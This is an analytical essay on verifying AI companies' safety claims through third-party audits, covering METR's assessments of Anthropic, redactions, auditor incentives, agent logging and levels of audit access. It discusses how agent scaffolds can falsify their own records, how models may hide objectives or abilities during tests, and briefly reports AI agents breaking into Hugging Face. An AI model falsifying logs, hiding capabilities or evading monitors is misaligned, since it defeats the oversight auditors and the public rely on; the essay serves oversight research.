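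Outsiders can still test whether the published conclusions are consistent with other information. Ajeya Cotra tried this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

The calculation starts from the two main sources of progress, growth in training compute and better algorithms. Call their yearly contributions *c* and *m*. If total progress doubles while compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithmic progress must speed up by a factor of

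(2(*c* + *m*) − *c*)/*m* = 2 + *c*/*m*

Cotra roughly estimates that the factor is 2.5 to 3 if compute contributes between half as much as algorithms and the same amount. Cotra then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experimental computing matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling output requires four to nine times the labour. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra arrives at roughly ten times the labour. Anthropic staff informally report that internal models speed up their work about twelvefold.

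The two figures are close, but their agreement only weakly supports METR's conclusion. The calculation depends on a very simple model of research, and METR's May review had criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey on a similar question. An outsider can show that the published numbers are consistent with each other, but cannot show that the withheld evidence supports them.

### A public claim and its private version

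METR's access also let it compare the public and private versions of a company statement. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

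Anthropic's best estimate was below two, so the public statement was not false. But readers could not see how close the estimate was to two, or that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. A rerun, hidden test set or signed benchmark record would not have revealed this, because the problem was how the company summarised evidence that only it held.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models it had on July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had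 already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it might "imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra compared METR's published assessment with the policy and thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

### Who sets the conditions

The company decides whether an auditor gets in and usually has some control over what the auditor publishes. Three METR projects from 2026 show how much these arrangements can differ.

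| Project | Main evidence | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Check of Mythos 5.1 | Information from Anthropic, plus a few tests | Anthropic could edit METR's draft, and METR approved the final text |
| Four-company pilot | Internal models and private information | Each company could withhold its information or leave silently, but could not veto the public report |
| Assessment of research speed | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact private information, but METR could disclose that it had |

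The most serious weakness in the pilot is that a company could withdraw without the public knowing. METR wrote a private report for each participant, and the participant then decided which non-public information METR could disclose. A company could withdraw at any time before giving that approval, apparently even after reading an unfavourable report. If ten companies joined such a scheme, five had serious problems, and three of those five left, the public would see seven reports, only two of which described serious problems, and might not know that the other three companies had ever taken part. NIST prevents this in its face-recognition tests by setting an early cut-off for withdrawal.

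METR was unusually open about its incentives. It admits that its dependence on good relationships with companies affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, but the published report may make the companies look somewhat better than a report by an auditor that would not need their cooperation again.

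The later Anthropic assessment had better terms in one important respect: readers learned how much of the key evidence was missing. In the pilot, METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. But Anthropic also influenced the scope of the later assessment, and a company that limits the scope can keep information out of a report without redacting anything. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and making models safe. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

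In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Its solution is to give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. On October 15 it announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

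Companies take a real risk when they open their systems to an auditor, because secrets can then leak from the auditor too. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. For unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved have access, and they use codenames in conversation. METR still had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

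Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is largely free of direct financial dependence on Anthropic. It took no payment for the assessment, and it reports on its Updates page about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. Operational independence is harder. METR says on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens that it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. It also notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

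An auditor's staff can also have conflicts of interest. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Disclosure is a sensible remedy in a single case, but such conflicts will probably recur, because AI companies often want to hire the people qualified to audit them.

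AI companies are increasingly expected to undergo audits. In September 2026, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Much will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors. Auditors can do honest work while being paid by the company they audit, as financial auditors are. But an AI company that can choose among several auditors may prefer one that objects to fewer redactions. A rule on who selects the auditor, and on what happens when the company replaces one, would reduce the pressure on auditors to accept redactions.

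An audit by itself also doesn't make a company fix anything. After the exercise at OpenAI, the company said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not verified this. Outsiders therefore have only the company's word for a safety claim about closed software. An auditor's contract should include a return visit to repeat the attacks that worked.

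### Whether secret evidence can verify a claim

An audit with secret evidence can verify a claim for the auditor. Everyone else has to decide how far to trust the auditor, and Bayes' rule shows what that trust depends on. Suppose an auditor endorses a true claim with probability *a* and a false one with probability *b*. Then

odds that the claim is true, after an endorsement = odds before × *a*/*b*

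Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. If the auditor endorses 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, an endorsement raises the reader's confidence from 50% to 90%. If the auditor still endorses 90% of true claims but also endorses half of false ones, perhaps because the company chooses what evidence to show, the reader's confidence rises only to 64%.

When the evidence is secret, readers can't examine the case directly, so they have to estimate *b* from the auditor's record and terms. METR's record is encouraging because it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic at least twice in 2026, in its May review and over the August risk report. But METR has also admitted being reluctant to include some unflattering claims, so readers can't infer much from the absence of minor criticisms.

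Trusting an auditor instead of the company can still be a large improvement. A company gains directly from convincing people that its product is capable and safe, while an unpaid auditor gains much less from a favourable finding, even if it wants to be invited back. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the assessment couldn't have happened otherwise. That is reasonable, because the alternative was probably no assessment of the internal data.

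Secrecy also matters less for some claims than for others. An auditor could check from logs whether a company used one attempt per task, whether it discarded any runs, and whether the tested scaffold had the same hash as the one on sale. Two competent auditors with the same complete logs should agree, so readers lose little by not seeing the logs. Secrecy matters much more for claims about the share of research progress due to AI, because experts can look at the same data and reach different conclusions.

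METR's investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents illustrates this difference. METR could say roughly how many agents communicated with one another and how many took part, but it could say only which motives seemed most likely.

When an auditor's judgments are open to dispute, the best remedy is to have someone else review the evidence. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers see the full assessment. A company could also let a second auditor examine the same evidence without seeing the first one's conclusions. If the two disagreed, readers would learn that the evidence was open to interpretation, even if neither auditor could describe it.

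Some of the evidence could also become public later. Anthropic says the redacted information could accelerate competitors, but that concern should fade as methods become outdated or widely known. The auditor could publish a hash of the complete evidence file immediately, and the company could agree to a date for releasing what is no longer sensitive. Anyone could then use the hash to confirm that the released file was the one the auditor had seen, and compare the evidence with the published conclusions. If some passages had to stay secret longer, the auditor could hash each part separately so that readers could still check the rest.

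## The least access each kind of claim needs

Even an auditor with full access to a company can't check the statement "our agent is safe", because nobody has specified what would count as unsafe. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, lists four things to fix before anyone looks at the evidence:

- the policy behind the claim, including its version
- the actions and the period the claim covers
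- the records that would settle it, and who writes each one
- the rule for turning those records into a verdict

The auditor must also be able to obtain the records.

Many published commitments fail at this stage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step or would act "as appropriate", and more access wouldn't help an outsider check promises this vague. The scores measure only what the documents promise, and a company may do more in practice.

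### Three verdicts on one claim

Zhao's main example is an invented firm whose agent summarises and emails documents. The firm says "a person approves every external email". Zhao rewrites this as a claim that, in March 2026, every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve the recipient and the exact attachment before the email goes out.

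The new claim is easier to check but narrower. It doesn't cover emails without attachments, so the agent could paste a confidential document into the body of a message without violating P-7. There is a real danger that audits will check too little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

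Three records bear on the claim, each with a different writer. The agent logs what it sends. An authorization server, which issues permissions, logs each approval. The mail gateway, which every external email has to pass through, logs each delivery with a hash of the attachment. An auditor who compares the records can reach one of three verdicts:

- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records include every email in scope, and every email complied.
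- **Contradicted:** at least one email in scope broke the policy. If the violation is a missing approval, the log that should contain the approval must be complete for the period.
- **Undecidable:** the evidence establishes neither, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao applies these verdicts to five states of the evidence.

| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that include an approval step | Claim undecidable | Settings don't show what the agent sent |
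| All three logs agree on an email, and the server logged its approval four seconds before delivery | This email complied | Three separate writers match |
| The agent's chat window logged a confirmation, but the server's complete log has no approval | Claim contradicted | The confirmation is not an approval under P-7 |
| No surviving record shows an approval, and the server's log for that hour is gone | This email undecidable | The missing log might have contained the approval |
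| The gateway shows four emails, but the agent's signed log has three | The fourth email undecidable | A person may have sent it from the same account |

The email with only a chat confirmation is enough to contradict the March claim. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every delivery to an approval. Even then, the logs wouldn't show whether the person understood what they were approving.

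A company might be tempted to lose inconvenient logs if their absence could make a claim undecidable. Zhao would report a lost log as a separate finding. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as auditors in other fields do. That seems sensible, because otherwise the company with the worst records might get the mildest report.

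### Why the agent's own log is not enough

Auditors already look for missing records, but agents make this harder because they often write the only record of their own actions. Zhao therefore sets three conditions for supporting a claim like the one about emails. First, the evidence must rule out unlogged violations, for example because someone other than the audited party records every action. Second, an independent record must show that a person approved the action, including important details such as the recipient. Third, the auditor must check separately that the log is complete, because signatures and hashes protect only the entries it contains.

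A short proof shows why the agent's log can't support the claim alone. Let *r*(*w*) be the records that the auditor reads if *w* is what actually happened. In history *w*₁, every email had an approval. History *w*₂ is the same except for one extra email, which had no approval and which the agent left out of its log. If the auditor reads only the agent's log, then

*r*(*w*₁) = *r*(*w*₂)

The auditor has to give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in *w*₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in *w*₁, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable". The gateway's log would help because it would contain the extra email, but signing the original log wouldn't, since its entries are the same in both histories.

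The proof assumes that the gateway's records are accurate, and it supports the claim only if no email can bypass the gateway. Zhao hasn't tested the method on a real agent.

Experimental evidence supports keeping a second record. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the scaffold wrote the run's record. They then made one scaffold falsify its record in 28 runs while protecting it with a chain of hashes, and the chain passed verification every time.

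The team also kept its own ledger, outside the scaffold, of the messages between scaffold and model. In one set of tests, comparing this ledger with the scaffold's record caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In a separate test, the best of the AI models that read only the scaffold's record noticed about half of the alterations.

Records can be incomplete even when nobody is dishonest. The open scaffold SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the scaffold rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one similar reason, its records were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 ordinary runs.

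Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging, starting in December 2027 for some uses. Zhao points out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. If one company makes both a closed agent's scaffold and its model, the company's model server can't provide an independent second record, so an evaluator, a customer or another outside party has to keep one.

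### What a developer could disclose about its scaffold

Some facts about a scaffold could be public even if the code isn't. Zhang and colleagues want every benchmark submission to include a "Harness Card" with seven groups of fields. The table lists every field, with settings from the fullest of the three scaffolds they tested.

| Group | What the developer discloses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs and how isolated it is; file and network access; time limits per task and step; maximum steps; how the evaluation starts | Docker container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
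| Tools | List of tools; format of their descriptions; how the scaffold selects them; error format; which errors trigger a retry; which tools the model can see | Task-relevant tools, short descriptions, structured errors |
| Context | Size limit; order of the material; compression; retrieval; lasting memory; caching | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps, five older steps retrieved by keyword |
| Scheduling | The agent's loop; rules for stopping, retrying, escalating, delegating and rolling back | Three attempts after a tool failure, rollback by up to three checkpoints |
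| Observability | Logs and other saved files; transcript format; checkpoints; traces; validation logs; whether anyone can audit failures afterwards | Full traces, last ten checkpoints |
| Verification | How the scaffold reads output; format checks; self-checks; tests; detection of anomalies; final check of the patch | Self-checks, full output validation, anomaly detection |
| Governance | Permissions; allowed and forbidden actions; limits on side effects; handling of secrets; points where a person must approve | A list of permitted tools |

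This would reveal far less than the source code or the prompts. The most sensitive field is probably the exact list of allowed and forbidden actions, which could help an attacker. A company could describe the type of rule publicly and show the list only to an evaluator.

The card has no explicit field for the number of complete attempts behind each score or for the version of the scaffold, though both would be easy to add. It is also only the company's own description. But in a sealed run, an evaluator could check the time limits and network access from outside, and could count the retries that pass through the relay. The rules for compression and self-checking are harder to confirm without reading the code.

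Besides the card, Zhang and colleagues want developers to test at least two models in at least two scaffolds. Cost is a weak objection, since their own 1,800-run grid cost $216 and a two-by-two grid with the same tasks and repeats would cost about $100. A bigger obstacle for closed agents is that a scaffold built for one company's model may not run another's.

### Four levels of audit

Disclosure gives auditors something to check. Checks can vary widely in depth, and Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to describe this range. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

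| Level | Duration and cost | Typical access | What an audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | API access to several versions, with visible reasoning and safety classifiers on or off; some documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious safety failures | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
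| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of logs; all safeguards removable; interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All model internals; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
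| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs everywhere; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year, and levels 3 and 4 perhaps in 2027 with enough investment. METR's September check of Claude Mythos 5.1, which included ten days of API access and a questionnaire, roughly fits level 1.

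The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels, similar to the scale above, from black-box access with little information to white-box access with comprehensive information. It also treats time as a separate part of access. Evaluators may not achieve much in a few days, even with very deep access, and Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

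Both proposals would let evaluators test versions without safeguards, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out. Companies can reasonably object that a malicious evaluator could use such a version in a cyberattack, and that detailed output probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge both risks and suggest temporary accounts, access limited to what each evaluator needs, and a log of who opened which files. Because a company could also learn to pass tests it can watch, Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the company can't monitor.

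Neither scale focuses on the scaffold. Brundage and colleagues list 37 types of access, including system prompts, model weights and board meeting minutes, but have no separate entry for the scaffold's source code. They call the list incomplete, and the level 3 authority to examine any system would presumably cover that code. A contract for auditing an agent should still name the scaffold, because "white-box access" may cover only the model.

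Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three uses for third-party assessments: confirming claims, adding independent methods and supplementing a company's expertise. Assessors can rely on the company's data when they supplement its expertise, but to confirm its claims they need enough access to find out if those claims are wrong.

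### The access that laws assume

Laws and standards may already assume more access than evaluators have. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examines 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks to measure this gap. For each one, it identifies what the document requires, what must be true of the model for that requirement to make sense, what evidence the document accepts, and what access that evidence implies. It then compares the implied access with what evaluators such as METR routinely had in 2024 and 2025.

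A green rating means evaluators can already check the requirement. Amber means they could check it with special access arrangements, and red means they don't currently get the access they need. In the table, 3 instruments are red, 16 are amber, and 1, Singapore's AI Verify, is partly green and partly amber. AI Verify is a toolkit that mostly tests measurable properties such as bias. The remaining instrument, a United Nations resolution, has no rating.

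These counts are shaky. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original text. They refer to four red ratings, apparently because they double-counted SB-1047, a California bill that never became law. They also write that its successor, SB-53, has no civil penalties, but Stelling and colleagues cite a section with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

The ratings don't follow the stated rule either. Eight of the amber instruments rely only on behavioural testing, which evaluators can already do, so they should be green. SB-53 is red and Article 55 of the EU AI Act is amber, although the table lists the same access for both. The colours seem to reflect how hard it would be to prove a model safe, though the law often requires less than that. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that many of these instruments are designed to require a sound process rather than a proven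 outcome.

Seth and Sankarapu's argument is better than their table. Behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability, or measure its bias. But they can't show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during the test produces the same record as a model that doesn't have one. Zhao's proof about the two email histories has the same structure, but here the additional evidence has to come from inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which simple classifiers, trained on a model's internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. This method needs access to the model's internals, and reading the scaffold can't replace that access.

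### From claim to access

The table below gives the least access that could support each of five common claims. No source gives the whole list, so the last column shows what comes from the sources and what is inferred.

| Claim | Least access | What remains unproved | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score: "solves 70% of these tasks" | Black-box access to the named version, its settings, and new tasks of the same kind | How the scaffold gets the score; performance on other work | Named version and rerun: Zhao. New tasks: inference |
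| Capability ceiling: "cannot do X" | A version without safeguards, visible reasoning, and time to try several scaffolds; model internals if it might hide its ability | That no better scaffold or method would succeed | No safeguards: Brundage and colleagues, Charnock and colleagues. Several scaffolds: inference |
| Rate of bad behaviour: "fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs" | Black-box access for thousands of realistic runs, with an outside record of the agent's actions | Rates below the limit tested; behaviour when the model doesn't suspect a test | Outside record: Dai and colleagues. The rest: inference |
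| Working safeguard: "blocks these attacks" | The agent with the safeguard on and off, and a description of how it works | Resistance to attacks that nobody tried | On and off: Brundage and colleagues. Enough for this claim: inference |
| Sameness: "we tested the agent we sell" | Matching identifiers for the model, tools and controls in both, from a party the company doesn't control | Whether the agent is any good; differences that the identifiers don't cover | Identifiers: Zhao. Outside party: inference |

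More access can't make a weak test informative. Zhao reran a benchmark for tools that detect when an agent has more permissions than it needs, and the results matched the originals byte for byte. One detection method scored 0.654 out of 1 overall, but a rule that flagged every agent scored 0.601. Zhao therefore recommends comparing any such score with a trivial baseline, which takes almost no effort.

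### One claim with increasing access

Suppose a company says, "Our agent solves 70% of these tasks and asks a person before every external action." The 70% is an average, so the agent can fail some tasks without disproving it, but one unapproved external action would disprove the claim about approvals.

The 70% score and the claim about approvals may not describe the same agent. Benchmarks usually run without a person present to approve anything. If the company switched off approvals for the benchmark, there may be no single configuration that scores 70% and also requires approval for external actions. The company should name one version, state that approvals were on, and specify who gave them and by what rule. It also has to define "external action". Sending an email or making a payment clearly qualifies, but opening a web page is less obvious, since the request can carry confidential data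 out.

With **API access to the model**, an outsider can run it in a substitute scaffold. A score of 70% would show that the model can achieve that result. The outsider still could not settle the claim about approvals, because the closed scaffold handles them.

With an ordinary account, the outsider can measure the product's score, within sampling error, and use new tasks to check whether the company fitted the agent to the public ones. To test the claim about approvals, they can give the agent tasks that involve emailing an address they control. One unapproved email contradicts the claim. If none arrives, they still can't settle the claim, because a hosted agent could contact other servers that they can't observe.

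In a **sealed run**, the evaluator controls the number of attempts and the time limits, which makes the score more reliable. If every external action must pass through the evaluator's gateway, and the evaluator's own server records each approval, the evaluator can support both halves of the claim for those runs. The company's model server must not have its own way to act, such as a built-in web tool, because those actions would bypass the gateway. An attestation can then show whether customers get the version that was tested.

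**Records from real use.** The approval claim covers every external action, including those in customers' offices. A customer can check its own share well if it runs its own gateway and authorization server, because it can then compare a month of deliveries and approvals without seeing any of the company's secrets. The result covers only that customer and that month. An auditor who sampled customers could estimate how often the agent skips approval, but couldn't confirm that every action was approved. The logs may contain private messages, so Zhao recommends keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs.

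None of these steps requires anyone to read the scaffold, unless the agent does much worse on new tasks and the company can't explain why.

### When someone has to read the scaffold

Outsiders are much more likely to need to read the scaffold's code if the company claims that its agent can never act without approval. Suppose the scaffold skips the approval step for addresses on a list of "trusted partners". A tester who doesn't know the list could run thousands of tasks without using one of those addresses, but someone who reads the code could find the exception in an afternoon.

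The alternative is to enforce the rule outside the scaffold. Zhao suggests that the mail gateway check for a valid approval before delivering each email. If every other external action goes through a similar check, a fault in the scaffold can't cause an unapproved action, and nobody has to read the scaffold's code to confirm this. If a customer can set up such a gateway, it is probably better than a code audit because it keeps working after the company updates the product.

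Checking what happens inside the scaffold takes more than a gateway. If a company claims that its agent deletes passwords before saving a transcript, or treats all users alike, someone has to read the code, the standing instructions and any part of the scaffold that runs on the company's servers. That person also needs a hash or similar evidence that customers get the same code. Reading it all on site, as in the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, would limit the risk of a leak.

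To check a claim about approvals, a reader mostly needs the code that runs tools and grants permissions, not the whole scaffold. If the agent has a command shell, the reader must also check the network rules of the machine it runs on, because a single shell command can send a file anywhere those rules allow.
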